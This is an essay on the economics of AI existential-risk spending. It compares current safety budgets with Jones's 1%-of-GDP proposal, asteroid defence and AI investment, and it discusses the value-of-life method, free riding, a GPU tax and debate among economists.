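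The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Matheny's figure estimates what protection is worth, which may be more than it costs. If a few hundred million dollars a year buys most of the protection available from asteroids, spending more would be wasteful. But the asteroid case makes it less convincing that governments spend little on AI risk because the risk is hard to estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids far better than anyone can estimate the risk from AI, and governments still spend little on it.

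### What the world spends on AI safety

The best-known estimate of spending to reduce AI's existential risk comes from the software engineer Stephen McAleese, who worked from grant databases. He put the worldwide total for 2024 at a little over $100 million, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column. That is about 0.03% of what Jones says the United States alone could justify spending each year.

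Grant databases record what foundations and public research funders give away, but they capture much less reliably what AI companies pay their own safety staff and what governments spend on work inside their own agencies. Companies also have no standard way to separate safety research from other research, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The true total is therefore higher than the estimate, and has probably grown since 2024. But even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 30, actual spending would still be $3 billion, or 1% of what Jones considers justified.

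Investment in AI is much larger. Hyperscalers, the large data-centre companies, are set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, according to the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). The article also quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that US AI investment will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

| Item | Amount per year | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and other recorded spending on AI's existential risk, worldwide, 2024 | Just over $100 million | 0.0003% |
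| The same, if the estimate is 30 times too low | $3 billion | 0.01% |
| Matheny's range for asteroid defence | $16–32 billion | 0.05–0.1% |
| Jones's 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 1% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 | About $560 billion | 1.8% |
| Investment by hyperscalers, 2026 | About $800 billion | 2.6% |

The hyperscalers will invest about $8,000 this year for each dollar in McAleese's total for 2024. This ratio doesn't by itself prove that safety is underfunded, because investors expect a return on a data centre and nobody earns one on a lower risk of extinction. The investment figures are better evidence of what an economy can afford. Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to grow by 1% of GDP between 2026 and 2028, the same amount that Jones proposes for safety.

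It is harder to say whether the money would achieve anything on that scale. Most safety spending today pays for research on aligning AI systems with human needs, understanding how models reach decisions, and keeping control of them as they become more powerful. DT Next describes a larger budget that would also pay for leading computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats who could negotiate treaties, and computing power. Going from $100 million to $310 billion would multiply the budget by about 3,000. The number of qualified researchers could not grow that fast, so much of the early money would have to go to computing power or higher salaries for the same people.

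None of this justifies keeping spending at its present level. By the break-even test, spending $100 million a year for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 2.3 million. Even a pessimist about safety research might accept that it could achieve such a small reduction. In his interview with Gilson, Jones says he doesn't know the exact amount to spend, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* describes current efforts as vastly insufficient.

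### Does it matter that everyone would die together?

The main objection to the method is that the VSL is based on small risks to individuals, which differ from the risk of extinction. A worker who takes a dangerous job faces a risk that is separate from other people's. If she dies, her family, friends and country carry on. Extinction would kill everyone at once, and economists have no wages or prices that show how much people would pay to avoid that.

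One reason the usual VSL may be too low for extinction risk is that extinction would leave nobody to inherit. A worker knows that if she dies, her savings and any life insurance will go to her family. That makes the prospect of death a little less bad for her, so she accepts a dangerous job for less extra pay than she would if the money disappeared with her.

The deaths of her family would matter more. Suppose she has two children and values each child's life half as much as her own. Extinction is then twice as bad for her as her own death, so the value at stake rises from 180 to 360 years of her consumption. At γ = 2, she would pay 26% of her consumption for ten years to remove a 1% risk, compared with 15% if she thought only of herself.

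However, an analyst can't double the national total on these grounds, because it already includes the value of the children's lives. Concern for a relative may also add nothing to the total. Suppose a woman cares about her brother's wellbeing as he himself judges it. She is glad that he is safer but sorry that he has to pay for it, so if the programme is worth exactly its cost to him, it is worth nothing extra to her. Her concern raises the total only if she cares more about his safety than about whatever else he would have bought with the money. Parents often feel this way about their children, so some increase is reasonable, though less than a doubling.

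Shared death might also be less bad in one respect, because extinction would leave no one to grieve. When people die separately, others grieve for them, and families pay for safety partly to avoid that grief.

Research on accidents gives little support for a large adjustment in either direction. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes compared attitudes to safety on the London Underground and on the roads. They found little sign that people would pay more per life to prevent accidents that kill many at once. People did value safety about 50% more on the Underground than on the roads, but for reasons such as having less control over the danger. Lack of control is a plausible reason to pay more for protection from AI too, since an ordinary person can do almost nothing to avoid the risk. But an Underground crash kills dozens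 of people in a city of millions, so attitudes to it may be a poor guide to how people value preventing human extinction.

Parfit thought that most of the loss from human extinction would come from the death of the last 1% of people, but he expected most people to disagree. If he was right about their views, adding up individual deaths matches public opinion fairly well, whether or not it is the right ethical approach.

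One reply to the objection is that policy already uses the VSL for shared dangers. The Department of Transportation uses the same value for aircraft, where families may die together, as for cars. Hall and colleagues used the VSL for Covid-19, and Shulman and Thornley used it for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Using the VSL for AI would therefore be consistent with existing practice, but this doesn't show that the practice reflects what people want, because agencies use a single value partly for simplicity and fairness.

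A better reply is that a programme can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 750. That is about 1 in 7,500 a year, well within the range of risks that American regulations address. The objection that economists measured the VSL only for small risks therefore applies mainly to estimates of what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and less to tests of a particular programme. The difference between separate and shared deaths remains at any size of risk.

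### Why people leave the cost to others

People spend little to reduce the risk, even though they might be willing to pay a great deal. The simplest explanation is that protection from extinction benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing.

Suppose again that spending $100 billion a year for ten years would lower the risk by 0.12 percentage points. Each American's share of the cost is about $2,900, and the reduction is worth about $8,200 to her, so everyone gains if everyone pays. But if she alone pays her $2,900, she lowers the risk by only one 340-millionth as much, which is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her. If everyone else pays and she refuses, she keeps her money and is almost exactly as safe. She therefore does best to refuse whatever the others do, even though she would vote for a tax that made everybody pay.

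AI companies face a similar problem, which Jones calls a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for all. He told Gilson that each laboratory thinks it should stay in the race because slowing down will not change what happens and it may be more careful than its rivals. In his paper, Jones describes huge "externalities", or costs and benefits that fall on people other than the decision-makers, and concludes that the result is almost certainly inefficient without intervention.

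Countries have the same incentive to let others pay, and it is stronger for smaller countries. A programme could be worthwhile for the United States even if it counted only American lives. A country of 5 million people with American incomes would raise only $4.6 billion a year by spending 1% of its GDP, and that sum would also have to lower the risk by 0.13 points to be worth the cost to its citizens. Small countries therefore have good reason to contribute almost nothing unless others agree to contribute too. Free riding explains why individuals, companies and small countries spend little. It is a weaker explanation for low spending by the American government, which can tax its citizens and could justify a large programme by the benefit to them if it worked. Doubts about the risk, or about whether spending would reduce it, probably matter more in that case.

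Smaller budgets elsewhere matter more because China is one of the leaders in the AI race. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that safety advocates still have to convince both sceptics and China that the danger is real. A Chinese government that thought the risk was negligible would have no reason to pay for safety or slow down, even if it were sure that the United States would do its share.

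Jones asks whether governments should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would make companies pay for some of the danger they create, and it would raise money that nobody has a reason to give voluntarily.

American AI investment is about $560 billion a year. If investment didn't fall in response, a tax of about 18% on all of it would raise $100 billion, and a tax of about 55% would raise $310 billion. A tax on chips alone would need higher rates to raise the same amounts, because chips are only part of the investment. It would also slow the growth of AI, which might reduce the risk further but would give up benefits that Jones's model of safety spending leaves intact. If only one country imposed the tax, companies might build their data centres elsewhere.

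In principle, a tax on harmful activity should equal the expected harm, but for AI this would be impractical. A 1% risk of extinction has a linear value of $34 trillion for Americans alone, more than 40 times what the hyperscalers will invest this year, so a tax that size would amount to a ban. Regulators and developers would also disagree about the risk. Charging companies only after harm occurs avoids the need for a forecast and may work for smaller accidents. But a company ignores damages beyond what it can pay, and nobody could collect damages after an extinction. A chip tax is therefore easier to defend as a way to fund research than as a charge equal to the expected harm.

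Jones also compares AI with nuclear weapons, which international agreements and institutions have helped to control. He thinks AI may be harder to control, because far more people might be able to cause a catastrophe with it.

### Economists for and against

In September 2026, the economist Justin Wolfers brought Jones's calculation to a wider audience with a post called *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* His argument, as he recalls in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers 2026), starts with airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $50 billion, and nobody sees airbags as an attack on driving. Wolfers suggests taking the same approach to AI and cites Jones's figure of 1% of GDP as a conservative one.

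The comparison with airbags makes it easy to see why paying to reduce a small risk can make sense, but the case for airbags is much easier to make. Engineers can count the lives airbags save, and drivers who buy them protect themselves. The benefits of airbags are also more than eight times their cost. To match that ratio, spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.1 percentage points, which is impossible if the initial risk is 1%. A smaller programme could match it, and a large one can be worthwhile with a lower ratio.

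In a follow-up post a few days later, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) considered the cost of slowing AI down. So much of the American economy now depends on AI that guardrails might cause investors to lose their bet. Wolfers thinks people should become more comfortable with that possibility. He estimates that the whole investment equals only a year or two of GDP growth, whereas the benefits and dangers of very powerful AI might be worth quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. He writes that he usually advises people to calm down and does not predict a disaster, but that he takes the possibility seriously.

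The lives at stake can fairly be valued in quadrillions of dollars, since 340 million Americans at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion. Reaching quintillions requires counting people not yet born. RealClearScience reports a calculation that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each and puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. That would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the value of the world economy.

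However, these totals should not be compared directly with the cost of a policy, because a policy only changes the probability of losing them. Lowering the risk to Americans by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion. Losing a few trillion dollars to achieve that would be a close decision, so the size of the cost matters. The money already spent on data centres is gone whether or not AI slows down. The real cost of a slowdown would be the growth that people give up from then on, which Wolfers himself describes as an extraordinary benefit.

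Other economists doubt that the risk deserves so much attention. Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, accepts that AI could conceivably cause extinction, but considers this far less likely than extinction through a nuclear war started by Donald Trump. He adds that his expertise in AI is very limited. He also distrusts AI executives' warnings. He argues that a fertiliser company would shut down if it found that its product could kill millions of people, and that AI executives would do the same if they believed what they say.

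Baker's ranking could be right without affecting the case for AI safety. A nuclear risk of 3% and an AI risk of 1% would both be worth reducing if the means were cheap enough. His argument about motives gives some reason to doubt forecasts from the industry, and the Clark Center Forum mentions cynics who see why companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. But a company that continues to build AI may believe its own warnings. If its rivals would carry on without it, closing would ruin it and barely reduce the danger. Baker also points out that many smaller disasters would destroy the company responsible. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to prevent those disasters, and some of the same precautions might lower the risk of extinction.

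In posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He thinks people confuse intelligence, which is general and well adapted to its surroundings, with the pursuit of goals, which even plants and insects can do. The right regulations depend on whether the laboratories are building distorted intelligence or superintelligence. If Acemoglu is right, a budget for controlling a future superintelligence could miss the harms that existing training methods cause. This is an objection to how the money would be spent, and it does not imply that people place a low value on their survival.

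High share prices for AI companies are weak evidence that investors consider the technology safe. An investor who bets on extinction can never collect, so even someone who puts the risk at 5% has good reason to buy the same shares as someone who puts it at zero. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the investment advice he has received from them is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, which would raise profits, but they also see some chance that it will kill everyone.
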